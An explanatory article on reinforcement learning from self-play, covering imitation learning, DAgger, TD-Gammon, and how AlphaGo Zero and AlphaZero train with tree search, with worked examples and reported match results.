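# Reinforcement learning from self-play in general environments

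## Learning from a fixed dataset and learning from interaction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, observes what follows and adjusts itself to raise a numerical score. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning in which the program practises against copies or earlier versions of itself. Its best-known products are DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games without studying any human games. Most machine learning starts instead from a fixed dataset, a set of training examples collected beforehand that stays the same whatever the program does. Large language models begin this way, by learning to predict text that people wrote.

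### The vocabulary in a small game

Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The *agent* is the player being trained, a system that observes, acts and learns from the results of its actions. Its *environment* is whatever it acts in, here the pile, the rules and the opponent. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a policy could be to flip a coin between removing one and two, or to leave a multiple of three whenever possible. In larger problems, the policy is usually a neural network. The *reward* is the number the agent is trained to increase, in this game 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

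The *value* of a situation under a given policy is the expected sum of the rewards from the current step to the last when the policy chooses the actions (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). The value of an action is the same expected sum when that action is taken first and the policy chooses the rest.

If both players choose their moves by flipping a coin, the player to move wins with probability 1 with one counter left, 1/2 with two and 1/4 with three. With four counters, taking one leaves the opponent three and wins with probability 3/4, while taking two leaves the opponent two and wins with probability 1/2. The value of four counters under coin-flipping is the average, 5/8. The same calculation gives 33/64, or about 0.52, for seven counters. A player who always leaves a multiple of three wins from seven against any opponent, so seven counters have value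 1 under that policy.

The reward in this game comes only at the end, and the learner cannot tell from a loss which move caused it. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) calls this the problem of temporal credit assignment. The learner must divide credit and blame for the final result among all the actions that led to it.

### Three ways to train

In supervised learning, the dataset pairs each input with the correct output. When the outputs are actions, researchers call the method imitation learning. Its simplest version, behaviour cloning, predicts the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Offline reinforcement learning also uses a fixed dataset, but the data includes rewards, so the learner can estimate which recorded actions turned out well. In online reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its own actions and learns from the results.

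| | Supervised learning (behaviour cloning) | Offline reinforcement learning | Online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the data | A demonstrator, beforehand | Whatever policy was acting during logging | The agent itself |
| What training fits | The demonstrator's action in each situation | The value of logged actions, and a policy that prefers the better ones | The value of the agent's own actions, a policy that earns more reward, or both |
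| Do the data change as the learner changes? | No | No | Yes |

The two fixed-dataset methods can produce very different policies in the counters game. Suppose the log contains many thousands of games between players who choose each move by flipping a coin. A behaviour cloner that fits this log learns to choose its moves at random too. An offline learner that averages the results for each pile and move will find that taking one from a pile of four won three-quarters of the time, while taking two won only half the time. If it picks the move with the higher average at every pile, it learns to leave multiples of three, a policy that nobody in the log was following. A learner trained on a fixed dataset can therefore play better than the people or programs recorded in it.

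But this worked because random play had visited every pile and tried both moves there. If the log records only the moves of a perfect player who goes first, it contains only piles of seven, five, four, two and one, with a single move at each. The offline learner then has no evidence about the result of any other move.

### Why an imitator drifts

Suppose a cloner trained to copy that perfect player slips once, taking two counters from seven. The opponent takes two of the remaining five, leaving the cloner with three, a position that appears in none of its demonstrations. Taking one would keep a chance of winning against a fallible opponent, while taking two would let the opponent take the last counter and win. The demonstrations give the cloner no reason to prefer either move.

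Standard supervised learning assumes that the situations a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that an imitator breaks this assumption because its actions affect what it sees next. They proved a bound on its extra cost, relative to the expert, that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the imitator errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets. At each step, the chance that it leaves the expert's path for the first time is at most ε. After that, it may incur the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Over all T steps, the expected extra cost is therefore at most T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, so a policy that is right 999 times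 in 1,000 on the expert's situations could incur an expected extra cost equal to a tenth of the maximum for the whole task.

The bound is a worst case, though real constructions come within a constant factor of it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes, which gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same ε and T.

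Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the learner make its mistakes during training. The learner first fits a policy to the expert's demonstrations. That policy then acts, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner adds these labelled situations to the dataset, fits a new policy to all the data collected so far, and repeats the cycle. The extra cost is now at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1, and the same numbers give a bound of 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

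The figures 10 and 0.1 are not directly comparable, because ε is the error rate on the expert's situations in the cloning bound and on the learner's own situations in DAgger's, where it may be harder to keep at one in a thousand. The full DAgger theorem also adds a remainder that shrinks with more rounds of training. DAgger helps when the learner can recover from mistakes, but if one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

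Ross and colleagues tested both methods on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track floating in space, where a badly steered kart falls off. A human supplied the steering. The cloned controller did not improve with more laps, because the laps were much alike and hardly any showed how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, which collected roughly 1,000 data points a round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and the demonstrations never showed Mario right next to one.

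Foster and colleagues later analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner for giving low probability to the expert's action. They showed that for a deterministic expert that follows one fixed rule throughout, error need not grow faster than linearly with the number of steps, and need not grow at all if the total reward on offer stays fixed. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with this. However, the main proofs assume that the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies tasks where the learner sees only part of the situation. It reports that error grows strongly with task length for cloning and more weakly for DAgger, and suggests that this growth is caused more by the learner's inability to represent the expert's policy exactly than by a shortage of demonstrations.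 The Mario experiment may be an example, since the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state and the learner was a linear classifier working from image features.

Continuous actions, such as a robot's motor commands, are a harder case. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where small disturbances die out on their own. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning if the data come only from the expert. The proof uses two different systems that the learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations, and a policy that imitates well destabilises one of them.

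Sufficiently varied demonstrations can avoid this problem without further interaction, and so can action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a case where the error of a one-action-at-a-time policy can grow as 2^H over H steps, while the error with chunks of k actions has a bound of order (k+1)^(H/k). For H = 20 and k = 5, that is about a million against 1,296, ignoring constants. An imitator's error can therefore grow as the T² law describes, but the law is a poor predictor of any particular imitator's error.

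### What interaction buys and what it costs

DAgger's only advantage is that interaction lets the learner collect data on its own errors. It still trains the learner to copy the expert's action, so it cannot find a better one. For that, the learner needs a reward, so that it can try actions the expert would not take and compare the results. Online reinforcement learning can do this in any situation the agent can reach, whereas an offline learner depends on someone else having already tried the better action. Researchers disagree about how much human data limit performance in practice.

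The first disadvantage of learning from interaction is that the agent has to explore. If it happens to win its first few games after taking two from seven, and then always takes two, it never learns that taking one is better. To find out, it has to try moves that look worse in some of its games. Imitation doesn't require this exploration, which Foster and colleagues give as one reason it often needs less data and trains more stably.

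The data also change during training. A player who takes one from a pile of four wins three-quarters of the time if it chooses its later moves by flipping a coin, and always wins if it has learned the rest of the game. Results from earlier games therefore reflect a policy the learner no longer follows, and the target it is fitting shifts each time it improves.

Finally, experience may be hard to get. A computer can play the counter game millions of times at almost no cost, but a robot must practice in real time with hardware that wears out. Tesauro made the same point about financial trading, where the learner may have only a fixed amount of historical data. For language models, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, distinguish a shortage of human supervision from a shortage of model-generated experience, which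 is limited by the number and length of the attempts that developers can afford to run.

### Self-play

An agent learning a two-player game also needs an opponent. Against one that chooses its moves by coin flip, the agent can win despite bad habits. Against a perfect opponent in the seven-counter game, a beginner that flips a coin wins at most one game in four. A copy of the agent is always available and about as good as the agent. *Self-play* is training in which the learner supplies its own opponent or its own tasks. When it supplies tasks, a proposer sets problems and a solver attempts them, and a single model often plays both roles.

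The idea goes back to Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), which describes a program that played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula for scoring positions after every move, while Beta kept its formula fixed for the whole game. Whenever Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. Samuel had also tried having one learning player handle both sides, with little success. The program came to play better than Samuel, and good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". Three decades later, Tesauro built TD-Gammon, a neural network for backgammon that started from random weights and chose the moves for both sides. After each move, the training rule shifted the network's estimate of the outcome towards its estimate one move later, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The dice provided much of the exploration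 because they produced positions that the network would not have chosen to reach.

TD-Gammon also allows a fairly direct comparison with learning from a fixed dataset, because Tesauro had earlier trained a network called Neurogammon on recorded expert games. Using only the raw checker positions, the self-play network matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games, even though Neurogammon also had a set of hand-designed features. With those features added, the self-play network became much stronger than Neurogammon, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. The strongest version therefore used some human knowledge of the game but did not learn from human moves. In places it improved on what experts knew. For about thirty years, experts had played certain opening rolls by exposing a checker on the 5 point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured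 splitting the two back checkers, and nearly everyone switched after this play had some success in tournaments.

### General environments

Backgammon and checkers have several features that make self-play convenient. The rules are known, so a computer can simulate the whole game. There is one opponent, and a copy of the agent can play that role. The task is already defined, and the final position determines who won. A *general environment* lacks one or more of these features. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no set of rules for predicting what its movements will do. A program that negotiates with several parties has no single opponent whose loss is its gain, and one that writes reports has no exact score.

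Samuel gave a similar list when explaining why he chose checkers. He required definite, known rules, and remarked that many economically important problems lack them. He also required a definite goal and an intermediate measure of progress whose direction the programmer knows. His program used the advantage in pieces, and he set its sign by hand as part of telling the machine its task. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, and training would make it better at losing its pieces.

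## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 legal moves and 80 moves per game in chess, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described two ways to reduce the search. A program can stop looking ahead at some position and estimate who is winning, and it can consider only moves that a good player might choose. The program it introduced, AlphaGo, used neural networks for both.

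### AlphaGo in 2016

DeepMind began training AlphaGo with behaviour cloning. A policy network learned to predict strong players' moves from about 28 million positions recorded on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it picked the human's move 57% of the time. DeepMind also trained a much simpler policy on human games, which matched the human move only 24% of the time but chose a move in 2 microseconds instead of 3 milliseconds, so it could play a game to the end very quickly.

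Next, the team refined a copy of the policy network through self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because training against only the latest version could have overfitted its play to that opponent. Training raised the probability of every move the copy made in games it won and lowered the probability of every move it made in games it lost. This method, called REINFORCE, penalises a good move in a lost game as much as the blunder that lost it, so it relies on many games to average out such errors. After about 1.3 million games, the refined network beat the original more than 80% of the time.

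A separate value network learned to predict who would win when the refined policy played both sides. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so a value network trained on complete human games memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, which gave errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

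During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search. It scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a *rollout*, a quick game that the simple policy played to the end from that position. With this average, AlphaGo won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two scores. The search used the network trained on human games to suggest moves, even though the refined network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggested that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning had concentrated on the single best one. Self-play therefore affected AlphaGo's match play only through the value network.

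This version did not use search during training. The next version, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, retrained its value network several times on the results of fast games that AlphaGo played with search.

### What AlphaGo Zero removed

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues stopped using human games in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, starts from random parameters and learns only from games against itself. Its network receives only the stones on the board over the last eight positions and the colour to play, without its predecessor's handmade inputs, such as the number of empty points next to each group of stones. AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts, and a single network replaces the separate policy and value networks.

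The announcement *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) credited the new training algorithm with making the system much more powerful and efficient. An experiment in the research paper suggests that the network's design also mattered a great deal. The team trained four networks on the same two million self-play games and measured their strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Replacing the older design with a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, gained over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks gained about 600 more, although the merged network was slightly worse at predicting human moves.

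### How the search works

For decades, most strong game programs used minimax search, which looks as far ahead as it can and assumes that each side will choose its best move. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes how Monte Carlo tree search departed from this approach in 2006 by sampling moves at random and deliberately leaving some out. The new method worked much better than minimax in Go. In its basic form, it runs many simulated games from the current position. Each simulation follows moves that have done well so far or that the search has rarely tried, adds a new position to the tree, plays random moves to the end of the game and records the result for every move along the path.

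AlphaGo Zero replaces the random moves with its network, written (p, v) = f(s). Given a position s, the network outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the result for the player to move. The estimate runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

For each legal move a from each position s in the tree, the search stores three numbers. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, also known as its prior. N(s, a) counts the simulations that have taken the move, and Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of the positions they reached. Each simulation has three steps:

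1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the simulation repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)). The sum runs over all moves b from that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores.
2. **Expansion.** When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search stores p as the priors of the moves available there and sets their visit counts and averages to zero. If the game is already over, the rules supply the result in place of v.
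3. **Backup.** The search goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count of each move and includes the new evaluation in its average Q. The evaluation changes sign at each step, because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

Early in a search, U favours moves to which the network gives a high prior probability. As a move accumulates visits, the denominator of U grows faster than the square root in the numerator, so U shrinks and the choice of move depends more on Q. While the search visits other moves, a move's U rises slowly, and the search eventually returns to it unless its prior is practically zero.

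Consider a position with three legal moves after nine simulations, with c = 1. The square root of the total visits is 3.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 3/6 = 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Two | 0.3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.225 | 0.525 |
| Three | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.15 | −0.15 |

The tenth simulation takes move two. Suppose it leads to a new position worth −0.10 to the player choosing among the three moves. The average for move two falls to (3 × 0.30 − 0.10)/4 = 0.20, and its visit count rises to 4. The three moves' scores are now about 0.42, 0.39 and −0.14, so the next simulation takes move one.

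If the search stops after ten simulations, the visits are 5, 4 and 1. Dividing by ten gives the search probabilities π = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The search has moved some probability from move one to move two because move two led to better positions than the network's prior implied.

### From games to training data

AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it draws its move at random according to the search probabilities π, so that the games differ. After that it plays the move that the simulations visited most. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Each position then goes into the training data with its π and the result z for the player to move.

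The program must also keep trying moves that the network wrongly rates as poor. A move with a prior near zero would get no visits, so its target would be zero and training would push the prior lower. At the root of each search, AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes the priors, weighted 75%, with random numbers that add up to 1, weighted 25%. A move with a prior of zero and a random number of 0.2 gets a new prior of 0.05, which is enough for the search to try it. If the move turns out badly, Q stays low and the search gives it few further visits.

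Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second, the cross-entropy, penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. The third penalises large parameters, which helps to prevent overfitting. The constant c in this term is different from the c in the search.

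In the example, suppose the player to move went on to win, so z = 1, and the network had estimated v = 0.2. The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. With natural logarithms, the policy term is −(0.5 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.97. Without the third term, the loss is about 1.61. Even if the network matched π exactly, the policy term would be 0.94. The training step raises the estimate v, makes move two more likely and makes move one less likely.

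The policy term does not include the result z. The search supplies a separate policy target for each position, even for the player who loses, so a good move in a lost game is not penalized as it would be under REINFORCE. This partly avoids the credit assignment problem for the policy, but the value estimate still has to learn from the final result alone.

The result of one game is a noisy measure of a position, so v learns the average result across similar positions. If the player to move wins 60% of games from these positions, the squared error is smallest at v = 0.2. AlphaGo Zero trained on all positions from its latest 500,000 games, discarding older games from weaker versions.

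AlphaGo Zero generated games, trained the network and tested new versions in parallel. After every 1,000 training steps, a copy of the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it as the generator of self-play games only if it won more than 55%. If the games are independent, a network exactly as strong as the current best would pass only about one time in fifty, so the test rejected most networks that were no better.

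### Why the network improves

Policy iteration is a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates the value of each situation under the current policy. Policy improvement then builds a new policy that favors actions with higher values. In the seven-counter game, one round is enough to get from coin-flipping to the winning policy. Go takes many rounds, and the program has to re-estimate the values each time its play improves.

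Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as an approximate form of policy iteration. In the improvement step, the search turns the network's move probabilities into better ones. Training then teaches the network to produce these better probabilities, so the next search starts from them. In the evaluation step, v learns to predict the results of the self-play games. The program chooses its moves in these games by search, so the results reflect the strength of the network and search together, which is greater than that of the network alone.

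Search can improve on the network because it uses information that a single pass through the network lacks. The network may miss a capture several moves away, while the search can play the moves out under the exact rules and evaluate the resulting positions. In the example, if the averages of 0.10, 0.20 and −0.30 are accurate, choosing moves by the network's priors gives an expected result of 0.09, and choosing them by the search probabilities after ten simulations gives 0.10. If the averages stayed the same for 1,600 simulations, move two would get about 1,370 visits and the expected result would be about 0.18.

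This improvement depends on accurate evaluations. Suppose the network has missed a threat to its stones, and the true value of move two is −0.20. Choosing moves with the priors would then give an expected result of −0.03, and choosing them with the search probabilities after ten simulations would give −0.06, so training on the search probabilities would make the policy worse. A deeper search might find the threat. If it did not, the program would play move two more often in self-play. It would then lose more often, and training would correct the error by lowering the network's estimate of the positions that follow, but only if the self-play opponent found the reply that exploits the error.

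In the final version of AlphaGo Zero, search still greatly improved on the network's own policy. After 40 days of training, the network alone had a rating of 3,055 Elo when it played its most probable move, while the same network with search reached 5,185. Training had not transferred all of the search's strength into the network.

### Expert iteration

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently discovered the same method and named it expert iteration. Their first version, which had only a policy network, came out after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before the journal published it. They describe the network as an apprentice and the tree search as an expert. The apprentice plays games to produce positions, the expert searches those positions, and the apprentice learns to imitate the results. The improved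 apprentice then guides the expert's next searches.

Expert iteration is close to DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. Anthony and colleagues note that a version of their algorithm that keeps all its past data becomes DAgger if the expert never improves. DAgger needs a fixed expert that is already good, whereas expert iteration improves the expert each time the apprentice learns. The expert can therefore start as a search that uses random play, with no human examples.

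Their experiments used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on a 9 × 9 grid. An apprentice first learned to imitate a plain Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. After several rounds of DAgger, the apprentice, without looking ahead, won 87 of 162 games against that search. When the apprentice guided the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. A plain search with twice as many simulations beat the original in only 56%.

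The same study compared training the network on the full distribution of search visits with training it only on the move the search finally chose. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on visits was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equal, the search splits its visits between them, so preferring either one adds less to the network's training loss than a mistake does when one move is clearly best. The visit distribution also helps guide the next search towards the other moves worth exploring.

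Expert iteration learned stronger policies faster than REINFORCE, starting from the same network, and its results varied little over five runs. The researchers attribute this to tree search, which considers several replies to each move and so keeps the policy from overfitting to the current opponent. After they added a value network and trained without human games, their program won 75% of games against MoHex 1.0, a strong Hex program, when each used 10,000 simulations per move. They could not test it against MoHex 2.0, which was about 250 points stronger than version 1.0 on an 11 × 11 board.

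Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the system built by Anthony and colleagues kept rollouts, trained its value network on games that the apprentice played without search, and never tested a new expert against the old one before using it. They estimated that AlphaGo Zero had used about 100,000 times as much computation for training. Both groups arrived at the same loop despite these differences, which suggests that the differing details were not essential, although the Hex results come from a much smaller game than Go.

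### What AlphaZero changed

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applies the loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Science* published a later account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). The network still produces p and v, and the loss is the same, but the team removed several features that suited only Go or complicated the training.

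AlphaGo Zero scores every game as a win or a loss. Chess and shogi can end in draws, so AlphaZero also allows z = 0 and trains v to predict the average result. An estimate of 0 could mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing, and the search treats these cases alike.

Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not affect who is winning. AlphaGo Zero used this symmetry to turn each training position into eight, and during a search it showed positions to the network in a random orientation. Chess lacks these symmetries because pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between the two sides of the board. AlphaZero used no symmetries in any of its games, including Go.

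AlphaZero also drops AlphaGo Zero's requirement that a new network win 55% of its test games. It keeps one network, updates it continually and always generates games with the latest parameters. This is simpler, but a bad update can immediately affect the games the program learns from. Samuel's checkers program had guarded against this by giving Beta a new formula only after Alpha had won with it.

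The team tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings specifically for Go. AlphaZero uses the same settings for all three games, except that the distribution of the random numbers it mixes into the priors depends on the typical number of legal moves. It runs 800 simulations per move during training, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600. The team trained a separate network from scratch for each game, with inputs and outputs designed around the rules. The chess network, for example, has outputs for 4,672 possible moves, and the program sets the probability of illegal ones to zero.

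Chess also tested the search method, because the strongest chess programs had used alpha-beta search, an efficient form of minimax, for at least four decades. Silver and colleagues offer a possible reason why Monte Carlo tree search works well with a neural network. The network's estimates contain errors, and minimax can carry the largest of them up to the move being evaluated. If ten positions are equally good and one is greatly overestimated, a search that takes the maximum will select that one. Monte Carlo tree search averages the estimates below each move, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

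Both programs learn from scratch but have the exact rules of the game built in. Their search uses the rules to list the legal moves, work out the position after each one and score finished games. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searches with a learned model instead.

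## What the AlphaGo and AlphaZero results established

### The match with Lee Sedol

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a professional who had won 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul. Go programs had stayed around strong amateur level for years, and Plaat recalls that experts had expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. In 2017, AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie.

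AlphaGo's most famous move, move 37 of its second game against Lee, surprised both him and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the main example of machine knowledge that people lacked. This version of AlphaGo had started by imitating human players, so a program can learn from human games and still find moves that experts would not expect.

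### AlphaGo Zero's results

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee, after 36 hours of training. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee in all 100 games they played under the time limits of the Seoul match. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

In those three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. At about 150 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, playing them one after another would have taken more than nine years, so DeepMind must have run over a thousand games at once.

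DeepMind then trained a network with twice as many residual blocks on 29 million games over 40 days. Silver and colleagues rated it against earlier versions in a tournament that allowed five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
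| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The ratings imply that AlphaGo Zero should win about 87% of its games against AlphaGo Master. In a separate match with two hours per player, it won 89 of 100 games. Without search, its network was only slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which used search on 176 graphics processors.

Silver and colleagues reported no games between AlphaGo Zero and people, so the evidence that it was superhuman comes from its wins over programs that had beaten the best human players. They also included the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches in the rating calculation, because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo were unrealistically high. These results are strong evidence of overall strength, but they do not guarantee a good reply to every opponent, and other researchers later trained adversaries that defeated superhuman Go programs.

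### Were human games holding the program back?

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. On positions from professional games, this network predicted the human move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's self-play network. The imitation network also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger.

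The self-play network may also have been better at predicting who would win. In the paper's table, its mean squared error in predicting the results of professional games is 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. According to the main text, however, the human-trained network was better.

The experiment shows that predicting human moves and playing well are different skills. Training a model to imitate players rewards it for reproducing their mistakes as well as their good moves, so past some point, predicting moves better may not make it play better. AlphaGo Zero did not have this limit, which is what Silver and Hassabis meant when they described it as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

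However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of using human games from the effects of other differences between the two networks. The human games were by amateurs, while the self-play games came from a program that searched before every move and kept improving. There were also far more self-play games. The original AlphaGo had learned from about 28 million positions from online play, while 4.9 million self-play games of 150 moves contain more than 700 million. Finally, the human-trained network learned from the single move a person chose, while AlphaGo Zero learned from the search's probabilities for all the moves. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues found that this change alone added about 50 Elo points.

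AlphaGo Zero's results do not show that human games are a harmful starting point. AlphaGo Master used the same architecture, learning algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It still beat top professionals 60–0, so learning from people first did not keep it at their level. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89–11, but Master also used handmade inputs and rollouts, either of which might explain part of the difference. Silver and colleagues did not report a cleaner test, in which two otherwise identical programs train for the same time, one starting from human games and the other from random play.

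In Go, self-play could replace human examples entirely and produce much stronger play than imitating amateurs did. It remained unclear how much an initial stage of imitation helps or hurts.

### AlphaZero and the Stockfish dispute

In 2017, Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches against the chess program Stockfish, the shogi program Elmo and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Stockfish and Elmo were recent computer champions that relied on alpha-beta search and many features designed for their games.

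| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Self-play games | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 | – | 40 | 21 million | 34 hours |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. These times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip.

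During the matches, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero's network apparently made up for the difference by directing the search towards better moves. But the programs ran on very different hardware, so these counts don't fairly measure how much computation each used.

Critics, including Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected to the conditions of the chess match. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves and spend it on hard ones. It ran 64 threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already evaluated. The version of Stockfish was about a year old. Chess programs normally start from an opening book, a prepared collection of good first moves, but the published settings do not list one.

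DeepMind addressed these objections in its 2018 *Science* paper with a 1,000-game match. Each game allowed three hours plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book.

Counting a draw as half a win, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and about 57% in the second, equivalent to leads of roughly 100 and 50 Elo points. The smaller lead is consistent with the complaint that the original conditions had exaggerated the difference, but AlphaZero was still the stronger program.

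The method also worked outside DeepMind. Volunteers built an open-source version called Lc0. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) reported in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that it was still competing at the highest level of computer chess.

### What AlphaZero learned about chess

Although AlphaZero had never seen a human game, it learned many of the ideas that human players use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, ran its network on about 100,000 positions from human games. They tested whether a linear formula could recover familiar concepts, such as check or king safety, from the network's internal activity. Such formulas recovered many concepts but did much worse on a network with random parameters, so AlphaZero's network had learned this information during training. Many of the concepts became easy to recover only after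 about 32,000 of the million training steps.

This kind of test shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A second analysis therefore looked at the network's estimates of who was winning. After about 128,000 training steps, these estimates implied piece values close to those beginners learn, such as a queen being worth about nine pawns.

AlphaZero acquired this knowledge differently than people did. In the oldest recorded games, nearly everyone opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players added other first moves over the centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. By the end of training, its first moves were about as varied as if it were picking at random from seven.

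Separate runs of self-play training can also lead to different styles of strong play, even in a game with fixed rules. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, the program strongly favoured the Berlin defence in two of four runs, while in the other two it favoured advancing the rook's pawn. Many human experts consider these replies equally good.

To find ideas missing from human games, Schut and colleagues compared the lines of play that AlphaZero's search selected with those it rejected, and looked for patterns in the network's activity that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if positions illustrating it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose the right moves in new positions, and if the pattern fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

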